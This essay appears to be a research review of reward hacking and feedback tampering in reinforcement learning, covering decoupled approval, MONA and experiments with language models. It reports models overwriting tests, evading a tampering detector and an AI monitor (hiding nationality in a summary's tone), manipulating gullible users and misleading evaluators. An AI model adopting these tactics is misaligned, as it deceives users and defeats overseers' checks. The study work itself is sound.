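Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on hard problems. They trained with GRPO, which generates several answers to each problem, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the spread of scores. When most honest attempts fail, an exploit such as "{" may be the only accepted answer in its group and so get a large share of the credit. Each accepted exploit counted for about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones.

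Prime Intellect found a less simple pattern when it secretly rewarded a model for using the word "silver" in short texts that also had to satisfy some stated rules. When the model got credit only for passing all the rules, which it almost never did, "silver" reached half of the texts in 38 steps. This took 47 steps when only the easiest rule counted, which the model already satisfied every time, and 77 steps with seven rules that the model could gradually get better at. If the model already satisfies the rules perfectly, every text gets the same score for them, so even a small hidden bonus can determine what training reinforces.

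A rule against the hack can make this worse. Prime Intellect banned the letter "v" to block the word "silver". The model also had trouble avoiding "v" in the rest of its text, so its honest score stopped improving and the hack spread further.

The order of the tasks also affects how soon a model learns to hack. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems. In one of their two set-ups, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would check the solution but didn't show the function, and a model could earn full reward by writing its own version. Models that hacked more at the start did not always reach a 50% hacking rate sooner. Models reached that rate sooner when the easy problems came first, possibly because the hard problems, which they rarely solved honestly, were left for later.

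Hacking also took hold earlier when the model generated more answers per problem. If a model hacks in 1% of its answers, there is a 15% chance that at least one of 16 answers contains a hack, and a 47% chance with 64. The researchers fitted a simulator to a few runs and used it to choose four new orderings of the problems. On average, hacking took hold 96.6% later with these than with the four standard orderings they compared.

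### Changing the algorithm while the source stays the same

A learner should not detect gains that fall outside the span over which it assigns credit. Experiments by Krueger and colleagues show that changing the training algorithm can expose these gains to the learner, even when the source and the reward stay the same.

In the test with two random numbers, both average zero, so the best honest guess for each is zero. A guess above 0.5 for the second number adds at least 0.25 to its expected squared error, but it makes the first number zero in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 therefore lowers the total expected error over the two rounds if the first number's variance is above 0.25.

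The outer loop that revealed this incentive was *population-based training*, which regularly replaces the worst 20% of learners. A learner that had recently made the bad guess could have an easier number to predict when the loop compared learners, and the loop would then copy its parameters.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. The rewards are:

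| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, and cooperating always adds 1 to the reward in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperation resembles an agent's efforts to win over a rater, which slightly lower its reward now and raise its scores later. Krueger and colleagues set the *discount rate*, which weights future rewards, to zero, so the agent should ignore the next round and defect.

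Without an outer loop, the agents almost always defected. With population-based training, they often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. This happened even when the outer loop compared the learners after every round, too soon for cooperating to raise an agent's reward within the same comparison. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the loop picked up a correlation, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too and so tends to score well. When they used an ordinary policy-gradient method as the outer loop instead, the agents cooperated only if that method added up rewards over more than one round.

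A correlation can mislead a learner even without an outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action by averaging the rewards that followed it. If the previous action were random, these averages would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But when an agent has been defecting for a while, its previous action was usually also a defection, so it usually gets −0.5, while an agent that has been cooperating usually gets 0. The two estimates can therefore stay close together. In three of five runs with a discount rate of zero, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

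The failure rate was lower in a larger set of runs, at 10 of 30, and the researchers had to set up the runs carefully to produce these failures. Each agent started as though it had just cooperated, with one artificial memory of defecting twice in a row. Without this kind of start, the agents always learned to defect. The result is a counterexample to the idea that a zero discount rate guarantees short-sighted behaviour, but it is little evidence of how often the problem would occur by chance.

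Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping* as a remedy. Several learners rotate through copies of the environment, so the benefit of one learner's investment goes to the next learner. In the two tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although a population of ten with replacement after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping eliminated the problem in Q-learning.

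Context swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender. Showing a user an article always increased that type of user's interest in the topic, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed the audience and its interests faster. When the two methods were compared at equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change above about 60% accuracy and less below it. The researchers infer that only fairly good predictors could take advantage of the incentive. They think context swapping was a poor fit because the copies of the audience became different from one another, so a recommender that suited one might not suit the next.

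The algorithm can also delay the discovery of a hack. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems that contained a loophole. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model exploited the loophole and its reward climbed to about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. The researchers then limited the updates to a few directions in parameter space, estimated from a short period of training on clean examples. In the strictest version, the reward did not reach about 0.9 within 400 steps. Across these experiments, the algorithm determined whether or how soon a learner found an incentive, while the source and its scoring rule stayed fixed.

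### Recognising an opportunity

Some forms of manipulation increase an agent's reward only when the feedback source has a particular weakness. An agent that can recognise the weakness can behave honestly the rest of the time and so avoid failed attempts. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a coding model can sometimes work out that it is in a simulated environment, and then tries tricks to get a better reward. To prevent this, developers have to make their simulations look as much like a real user's computer as possible.

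In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tracked how this kind of knowledge develops. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on tests that had three loopholes, and regularly asked it about a fixed set of solutions. The model became noticeably better at judging whether a solution was correct by about step 27, and at predicting whether incomplete tests would accept it by about step 47. By step 103, it could often explain how a wrong solution would pass the tests, but it didn't begin hacking frequently until around step 164.

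Larger models hacked much more often. By the end of training, the model with 1.5 billion parameters hacked in 8% of its answers, compared with 48% for the 7 billion model and 65% for the 14 billion model. The smallest model also remained poor at answering the questions about loopholes, which suggests that it lacked the capacity to recognise them.

A model that can find exploits won't necessarily use them. EleutherAI fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B on 13 kinds of exploit. Both models then found about 35% of exploits of 13 other kinds when asked to look for them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

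A model that has learned to exploit a weakness may still know how after the weakness is fixed. When Beigi and colleagues switched a hacking model to complete tests, its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%. After 80 steps, they brought back the tests with loopholes, and frequent hacking returned in 22 steps instead of 164. So if a developer replaces a weak script with a careful engineer and later goes back to the script, the agent may resume tampering much sooner than a new agent would learn to tamper.

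### Where people and programs differ

When an engineer reads an agent's messages, the agent can influence her beliefs through its ordinary work. A language model constantly varies its tone and confidence, so training will probably sample many small ways of making a better impression on her. Overwriting a test requires particular commands and write access to the right files. Some kinds of influence over people are therefore easier to discover by trial and error than test tampering is, although a coding agent that already knows how to tamper with tests may not need much exploration.

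A script usually returns a score in seconds, whereas Jackson and colleagues report that users of Composer, Cursor's coding agent, give feedback within an hour of a suggested edit. They expect this delay to grow as agents work on bigger tasks. Developers can store the agent's actions and update the model once the scores arrive, so a delay alone doesn't stop the learner from discovering that manipulation raises its score. But the learner has to credit the score to the action that earned it, which Cursor notes is getting harder as a single attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If one reward covers the whole attempt, an early manipulation gets credit along with everything else the agent did, and the learner may need many attempts to isolate its effect.

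People also choose when to respond. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chat models in production, found that users often gave no rating to an early clarifying question and then reacted to the final answer. Models trained to predict a thumbs-up came to score long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so flattery can look like the cause of the rating. The developers decided not to use these predictions directly as rewards in online training. A test script can also have a badly designed scoring rule, but it doesn't choose which answers to score.

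When changes to the feedback source persist across episodes, influencing it can become more valuable but harder to learn. Suppose a coding agent makes eight attempts at the same problem. If each attempt has its own copy of the test folder, an attempt that overwrites the tests scores 1.0 while the others average 0.6, and training favours the tampering. If all eight share one folder and the first attempt overwrites it, they may all score 1.0, in which case subtracting the average score leaves every attempt with zero and training doesn't favour the tampering.

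An engineer's memory, like the shared folder, can carry influence from one attempt to later ones. If one flattering note makes her more lenient towards the next 50 answers, most of the benefit goes to answers that contained no flattery. Assigning raters at random has some of the effect of context swapping, since a different copy or version of the agent may receive the reward for winning a rater over. Developers can't reset an engineer's memory after every attempt as they can a script's files. Some developers avoid the problem by crediting each action only with approval given at the time.

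Differences between raters can protect them as a group from manipulation. Suppose a false claim gets 1.0 from the 40% of engineers who believe it and 0.2 from the rest. Its average is 0.52, so if honest work scores 0.6, training discourages the claim. A script that accepts the claim gives it 1.0 every time. The protection disappears if the agent can tell the raters apart, because it could then make false claims only to the people who believe them. Inconsistent ratings also slow the learning of both honest and manipulative behaviour. Jackson and colleagues say their signal from users is so noisy that they need large batches to see any progress.

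How developers collect feedback may matter more than whether it comes from people, because an agent can't influence the ratings behind a frozen reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give an answer a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates to the chat model, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.95. A frozen model can therefore track people's reactions closely without letting the agent influence them during training, though the developers warn that their model mostly captures positive tone. Krueger and colleagues call offline training a common but potentially brittle way to hide incentives, because practitioners may not know which later changes would reveal them.

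When a recommender trains online, it can influence the users whose reactions train it. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares a recommender trained on users' live reactions with one trained on a reward model. Watch time rose by 0.610% with live feedback and 0.537% with the reward model. According to the report, live reactions reduce the risk of reward hacking because they reflect users' real preferences. This is plausible for reward hacking that exploits errors in the reward model, but watch time would also rise if the recommender had changed what its users wanted to watch.

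So far, the exploits that Composer has learned from live feedback have targeted weaknesses in the software that turns people's behaviour into rewards, rather than influencing the people themselves. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the agent learned to make one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward function didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written.

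An agent with memory can also discover a weakness without any change to its parameters. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five language models played a series of text games while remembering the earlier ones. Three of the models found ways to cheat, often only after several wins and losses, and once they had cheated, they almost always cheated again. An assistant that keeps notes on its users could similarly learn that a particular person never checks its work, and could use this long after its training had ended.

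## Decoupled approval

An agent that gets a high score for overwriting its tests will learn to overwrite tests. One way to prevent this is to make sure the inflated score usually goes to some other action. Uesato and colleagues do this by having the agent carry out one action while asking for feedback on another, and training it only on that feedback. They call the method *decoupled approval*.

### Feedback that an agent can corrupt

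Standard reinforcement learning theory assumes that the reward reaches the agent exactly as the designer intended. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, replace this assumption with a *corrupt feedback Markov decision process*. It treats the feedback source as part of the world that the agent acts on. At each step:

1. The agent observes the state s, carries out an action a, and sends the source a query k.
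2. The source produces its true feedback, δ(s, k).
3. The action changes the state to s′.
4. The agent receives c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), where c is the *corruption function*.

The mathematics is the same whether a person or a script gives the feedback. For the personal assistant described earlier, the state includes the user's state of mind, and the corruption is the difference between what she reports and what she would have wanted before any manipulation. For a script, the state includes its files, and the corruption is the change the agent's edits make to the score. Kumar and colleagues also see no difference between changing the function that computes the feedback and changing its output at every step, as long as the agent observes the same feedback.

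If reward corruption can take any form, no agent can reliably learn what its designer wants. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a household robot that gets the maximum reward when it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its reward sensor. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 when it bakes cakes. Those rewards might be correct, or baking might be worth 1 and the shower 0, with the corruption swapping them. The robot would observe the same rewards in both cases, so it would behave the same way. If it spends 70 of its 100 steps in the shower and the rest baking, it earns 70 in the first case and 30 in the second. The best it can guarantee is 50, by dividing its time equally.

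The general proof uses the same method. For any true reward function R with values between 0 and 1, one can pair the function 1 − R with a mirrored corruption that produces identical observations. A policy's true rewards in the two worlds then add up to the number of steps, so a policy that does well in one does badly in the other. Every policy's worst-case shortfall from the best possible reward is at least half that of the worst policy.

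Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can still do almost as badly as possible even if it knows that only a few states are corrupt and treats rewards only as evidence about what its designer wants. This can happen when the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. For example, if a robot receives a falsely high reward while standing in the shower, nothing it observes elsewhere contradicts that reward. They call a corrupt state like this "self-aggrandising".

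If the robot could also receive reports of the shower's value while in the kitchen and the hall, it might discover the error. Everitt and colleagues call this *decoupled* reinforcement learning. If at most q states are corrupt, a majority vote among reports from more than 2q states gives the true value. This works for a faulty sensor whose errors depend on where the robot is. It wouldn't help with a person who wrongly believes that robots belong in showers, because her reports would be wrong in every room. So although the source of the corruption makes no difference in Everitt and colleagues' basic model, it can determine whether decoupling works.

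### One action and one query

Uesato and colleagues apply decoupling to actions instead of states. A supervisor gives an action an approval score, taking its long-term consequences into account. Training can therefore be myopic, meaning that it credits each action only with its immediate score.

Decoupled approval builds on *approval-directed agents*, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. These agents choose whatever action their overseer would approve of most. In a simple version, the agent describes each action and waits for a score before carrying it out. Tampering can't affect its own score because the score comes first, but the agent can't do anything until someone provides one.

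Decoupled approval lets the supervisor answer later. The policy-gradient version repeats these steps:

1. Observe the current state, s.
2. Sample an action, a, from the policy.
3. Sample a query, k, from the same policy, independently of a.
4. Carry out a, which changes the state to s′.
5. Receive the score for k, including any corruption that a caused: d = c(s′, k, δ(s, k)).
6. Change the parameters by α · d · ∇ log π(k | s), where α is the learning rate.

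If the third step set k equal to a, this would be ordinary policy-gradient training on approval. With independent sampling, a coding agent might overwrite a test while asking about fixing the bug, and the inflated score would then go to fixing the bug.

Since no method works against every kind of corruption, the proof needs an assumption. Uesato and colleagues assume that corruption adds the same amount to the score of every query, so that d = δ(s, k) + c_s′. The expected update, leaving out the learning rate, is then

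E[(δ(s, k) + c_s′) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c_s′] · E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The last term separates into two expectations because the corruption depends on a, and the agent sampled a and k independently. Its second factor is zero:

E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0.

The query probabilities always add up to 1, so changing the parameters can't change their sum. This leaves only the first term, which equals the expected update without corruption.

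### Working through the numbers

Suppose the agent does its task with probability 0.9 and tampers with probability 0.1. The supervisor's true approval is 1 for the task and 0 for tampering, but carrying out the tampering adds 5 to whatever score the agent receives.

In ordinary training, doing the task scores 1 and tampering scores 5. The agent tampers with probability 0.1, so the average score is 1.4. The expected push on tampering is its probability times the gap between its score and the average, or 0.1 × (5 − 1.4) = +0.36. This is positive, so training makes tampering more common.

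Under decoupled approval, there are four possible combinations:

| Action carried out | Query | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Task | 0.81 | 1 |
| Task | Tampering | 0.09 | 0 |
| Tampering | Task | 0.09 | 6 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 0.01 | 5 |

Queries about the task now score 1.5 on average and queries about tampering score 0.5. The overall average is still 1.4, so the push on tampering is 0.1 × (0.5 − 1.4), or −0.09. Without corruption, it would be 0.1 × (0 − 0.9), which is also −0.09.

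Individual updates can still make tampering more likely. If a single parameter controls the probability of tampering, as in the earlier toy policy, the combination in the last row raises that parameter by 5 × 0.9, or 4.5. This is 50 times the average push in the other direction. It happens only once in 100 steps, but the agent still needs many small updates for the average push to determine the overall result.

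### Tampering that raises only its own score

The proof fails for what Uesato and colleagues call *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise the feedback on queries about themselves. Suppose tampering adds a bonus b only when the query is also about tampering. If the agent tampers with probability p, a query about tampering scores p × b on average, while a query about the task scores 1. Training therefore favours tampering when b is greater than 1/p.

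| Probability of tampering | Bonus needed for training to favour it |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | More than 100 |
| 0.1 | More than 10 |
| 0.25 | More than 4 |
| 0.5 | More than 2 |

In ordinary training, any bonus above 1 would be enough to make an agent learn to tamper more. Decoupling therefore protects well against tampering when it is rare, but much less when it is common. With a bonus of 5, the threshold is a tampering probability of 0.2. An agent that starts at 0.1 will on average learn to tamper less, and one that starts at 0.3 will learn to tamper more, although the source would score them in the same way. Uesato and colleagues suspect that keeping self-aggrandizing actions rare enough would preserve the right incentives with high probability, but they leave the proof to future work.

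People and programs are both open to both kinds of corruption:

| Source | Raises the score of every query | Raises only the score of queries about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | A compliment puts her in a generous mood. | An argument convinces her that overwriting tests is good practice. |
| Script | A command adds 5 to every score it reports. | A new line in the script awards 5 points to any command that edits the tests. |
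| AI judge | A note in the project files tells it to mark generously. | A note in the project files says that this team allows agents to overwrite tests. |

Tampering that makes an engineer more generous may not raise every score by the same amount. If she can only type 0 or 1, she can't give a good fix more than 1. Suppose the agent tampers with probability 0.1, and tampering makes her type 1 for everything until the next step. Queries about the task still score 1, while queries about tampering score 0.1 on average instead of 0. The assumption that tampering raises all scores equally fails, but training still favours the task. If the effect were permanent, every query would score 1 from then on and the agent would learn nothing more from her.

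Decoupling also can't help when the query itself is misleading. The hurried reader described earlier believed a message saying "Fixed. All tests passed." A query about sending her that message shows her the same words, so she will probably approve of them whether or not the agent sends anything. The error is then in δ, the supposedly true approval, which Uesato and colleagues assume is accurate. A script that searches for the phrase has the same weakness. Decoupling can still help when the action is a command that overwrites a file, because describing the command in a query doesn't run it.

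Decoupling can fail when a test script provides the feedback, because the script has to run the code and can't evaluate a description of it. This is true even though a coding agent usually influences scripts by changing files and people by using words, which might suggest that decoupling is better suited to scripts. If developers run each query in a separate copy of the project, a command that overwrites the tests will overwrite them in that copy and pass. The tampering has then raised its own score, and sampling the action separately has achieved nothing. To prevent this, the developers could restore the original tests before scoring the copy, or have a person or an AI judge read the command instead.

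Kumar and colleagues expect tampering to be harder to avoid when the task involves talking to the supervisor than when it involves moving objects, because the agent is already influencing the person who scores it. They think cases that don't involve people can be difficult too. In one example, an AI running a trading firm makes subtle changes to the program that calculates its profits. The firm could check the figures by selling all its assets, but this would be so expensive that it discovers the problem only after losing a lot of money.

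### Apples and movable blocks

REALab is a simulated 3D world for testing whether agents tamper with their feedback. It stores feedback in *registers*, which are pairs of blocks whose distance apart represents a number. The agent can push or carry the blocks, which changes the number it receives. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later ones. The feedback can represent input from a person, a program or both.

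Uesato and colleagues trained agents on a task called Unlock Door, in which small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. Standing on a sensor unlocks a door to a large apple, which is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small apples first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

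| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% rate is a reasonable estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched this rate. But most of the improvement over ordinary training came without decoupling. The ordinary agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples, while the approval agents tampered only if they came across a block on their way to an apple. The approval agents received a different kind of feedback and were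 also trained myopically, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

The "approval" came from a neural network rather than a person. The researchers had already trained this network on the same task with secure rewards. It had no information about tampering and wasn't designed to discourage it. The results average two training runs per method. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except in ordinary training, where they differed by about 20.

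The tampering detector is a useful comparison because it was meant to solve the problem by changing what the source rewards. It was another neural network, and before it was used in training, it caught every episode of tampering by an agent it hadn't seen. The researchers then penalised an agent whenever the detector suspected tampering, and ended the episode if the estimated probability of tampering went above 0.5. The agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. It tampered without triggering the cut-off in 46% of episodes.

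In a second task, agents had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones. The researchers used an approval network that they had trained to avoid tampering. The ordinary agent tampered in 68% of episodes, while every approval agent tampered in 1–3%, with or without decoupling. Decoupling may add little when the feedback source already disapproves of tampering.

In a third test, the researchers generated 1,000 small random environments in which the assumption of equal corruption held exactly. They counted an agent as successful if it achieved more than 80% of the true return of the agent that supplied the approval. The decoupled policy-gradient agent succeeded in all 1,000 environments, while the version without decoupling succeeded in 35%.

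The Q-learning agents needed an extra correction because they usually choose the action with the highest estimated value. When tampering has the highest estimate, an agent will often tamper and request feedback on tampering at the same time, so tampering collects many inflated scores. When the task has the highest estimate, the agent mostly requests feedback on the task, while the feedback is uncorrupted. Tampering can therefore look better over the whole run, even though the query has no effect on the corruption. A similar correlation distorted learning for the Q-learning agents in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier.

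The correction gives larger updates to queries that the agent was unlikely to make. In a small test with two actions, the agent chose the right action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs with the correction, 15 without it, and none without decoupling. In Unlock Door, leaving out the correction raised the decoupled Q-learning agent's tampering rate from 12% to 19%.

These experiments leave out some of the hardest cases. Kumar and colleagues note that moving the blocks can change every later score by a constant, but can't permanently raise the score of one particular action. But if an agent convinces an engineer that overwriting tests is good practice, the engineer might approve of it for months.

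### Approval one step at a time

The approval agents in REALab avoided most tampering without decoupling. MONA (*myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*), the method from Farquhar and colleagues introduced earlier, also relies on myopic training. Its approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be later. Unlike decoupled approval, MONA scores the action that the agent actually takes.

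Two of the three experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. One was the coding experiment described earlier, in which ordinary training led the model to write trivial tests for its own code. After about 500 steps, for example, it answered a list-sorting problem by writing the same test ten times with an already sorted list. Its code returned the list unchanged, while the MONA model's code sorted it.

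In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A separate AI monitor penalised summaries that referred to the applicant's nationality. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and an incorrect one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

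The MONA model scored about 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher, although its summaries almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, for example by describing the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English. When the researchers switched the nationality on the applications and changed nothing else, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed. Each method had five training runs.

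The monitor may not have caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary model still hid the information in its tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third experiment used a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the episode would end when the camera detected it. If the agent first blocked the camera with a box, it could push in both boxes for a reward of 2 instead of 1, minus a small penalty for each step. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this. With accurate approval, the MONA agent pushed in one box. A MONA agent that started with a policy of always blocking the camera learned to stop blocking it.

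How the overseer arrives at the approval makes a large difference. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the result of its decision as the approval. The model being trained learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy, and nationality again affected the decisions. Farquhar and colleagues compare this set-up to decoupled approval because the agent no longer coordinates with its own later actions, although it can still coordinate with the frozen model.

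They therefore recommend basing approval on whether an action looks sensible to the overseer, not on what happens after the agent takes it. This can make one source safer than another even if both try to predict the same thing. Suppose the overseer asks a prediction market how well each loan summary will do. Traders who notice the hidden nationality will expect the summary to earn a high reward, and they may bid up its price without saying why. A person who judged the summary herself might not notice the hidden information, but then she would have no reason to reward it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returns to the grid experiment to study how MONA's protection depends on the way developers construct approval.

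MONA doesn't prevent tampering that increases reward within a single step. In the coding experiment, the model could still have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. It also doesn't stop a chatbot from flattering a user who rates each reply separately.

### What decoupling costs

Under decoupled approval, people judge actions that the agent never carries out. An engineer who scores a finished change can run the code and see what happens. If the agent only proposed the change, she has to imagine the result. This may be easy for a two-line change, but for one that affects 40 files it could take her longer than making the change herself.

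The overseer's approval also has to be accurate about the long term, because MONA's training ignores later rewards. If she rejects a good plan because she doesn't understand it, the agent learns not to propose it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing AI, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players initially took the move for a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. Ordinary training could discover it safely because Go has a perfectly reliable score. An agent trained with MONA would have found the move difficult or impossible to learn, because the overseer would have had to see its point in advance. In 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct by other means.

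The amount of feedback required is another problem. Most agents in Unlock Door trained for about 100 million steps. A person answering one query per second without a break would need more than three years to score that many. Other methods can learn from much less feedback. Uesato and colleagues cite systems that learned an Atari bowling game and simple levels in Minecraft from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. Developers could also train a reward model to answer the queries, though the approval would then include the model's mistakes.

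Larger actions would need fewer answers, and people find it easier to judge "move the cup to the shelf" than a list of motor commands. But a large action can contain an entire act of tampering. The engineer would probably approve of "get the build working", but that might involve 30 commands, one of which overwrites the tests.

The guarantees also apply only to training. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether an agent could develop a tendency to tamper even if well-designed checks prevented tampering throughout training. Farquhar and colleagues similarly warn that a model might carry out a multi-step hack that MONA never rewarded, if its other training gave it a character inclined to do so. If a model already knows how to overwrite tests but almost never proposes doing so in training, decoupled approval will have almost no chance to discourage it.

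## Experiments with language models trained on different feedback sources

In most experiments where language models learned to manipulate their feedback, a program supplied that feedback during training. These experiments include two well-known ones about manipulating people. The results show how a scorer's weaknesses affect what a model learns, but provide little direct evidence about whether it matters that the scorer is human.

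### Simulated users

Williams and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training, on ratings from simulated users. Language models played these users, usually another copy of Llama. In each round, the latest version of the model talked to the users, and the researchers labelled conversations with especially good ratings as thumbs up and those with especially bad ratings as thumbs down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation to make the model more likely to give answers like those labelled thumbs up and less likely to give answers like those labelled thumbs down.

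The researchers gave the simulated users a different weakness in each of four tasks:

| Task | Weakness of the simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing a personal problem | Likes support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | To encourage the desire |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Can't see that the booking failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
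| Advising on a risky choice, such as whether to try smoking | Enjoys the risky choice and then gives higher ratings | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Answering political questions | Likes agreement | To agree with extreme views |

Before training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some of its advice on risky choices. It learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

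These conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers also tried rewarding the model over up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to make it noticeably more harmful. So the experiments show manipulation that is rewarded almost immediately, but can't show whether a model would learn to win a user's trust over several weeks.

Because it may seem unrealistic that every user would reward encouragement to take drugs, the researchers divided the users in the personal-problem task into "gameable" users, who rewarded it, and users who preferred good advice. When only 2% were gameable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave the others appropriate advice.

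The model distinguished gameable users from others by the background information at the start of each conversation, which implied that gameable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot and that the others were independent. After training, the model gave different advice in response to two introductions that were almost identical except for the user's character. The result also held when the background didn't describe the gameable users as gullible, so the model could learn to use other cues.

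Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and good advice gets a reward of 1 from an ordinary user and 0 from a gameable one, while harmful encouragement gets the reverse. A model that always gives good advice averages 0.98, and one that always encourages harm averages 0.02. If the model can't tell the users apart, training strongly favours good advice. If it can, it can average 1.00 by encouraging harm only with gameable users and giving everyone else good advice. A developer who watched only the average reward would see a rise of 0.02.

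Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will score it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user, however, may tell the model about their job, their worries and how much they rely on it. This could make users a riskier source of feedback than paid annotators, even if both groups have the same weaknesses.

In one attempt to remove the harmful behaviour, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it considered harmful before the model trained on them. In the booking task, this filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But the model learned to discourage people from booking at all, for example by asking whether they were sure they wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. GPT-4o-mini had caught the lies more reliably than the discouragement. The starting model,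 the task and the simulated users were the same with and without the filter, so this is good evidence that changing which exploits a feedback source catches can change which one a model learns.

Adding ordinary safety training data had little effect in the personal-problem task, even when it made up 75% of the total. It did improve the models' results on standard safety tests, which could give developers false confidence.

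When the researchers asked a trained model to reason before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user and usually didn't mention ratings. A model's written reasoning can differ from the process that produces its answers, so these justifications may not show why it gave the advice.

In this training, the model learned to manipulate people from ratings given by programs, with no people taking part. The ratings resembled those that some people might give. By the sameness argument, a person who gave the same ratings and left the same text for the model to read would have produced the same updates. The simulation can't show how many real users would rate conversations this way, but the researchers argue that their results matter as long as a small minority would.

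### Misleading human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did test their models on people, but only after training. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, but here three automated rewards stood in for the people:

- For questions about a long text, a *task-specific* reward model imitated people's verdicts on answers and the arguments for them.
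- For the same questions, a *general* reward model imitated users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models.
- For programming problems, a script gave 1 to code that passed the two simplest tests and 0 to code that failed either.

The researchers then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without saying which were which. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a text, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could run the code and write their own tests.

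| Training reward | Increase in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. The student evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't putting in less effort.

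In the programming task, the model learned to mislead people by training on feedback from a script that ran only the two simplest tests. The researchers chose these tests because a pilot study found that people mostly judged programs by writing a few simple tests of their own, about 2.4 per program. The script therefore checked only easy cases, as people tended to, and its scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between evaluators.

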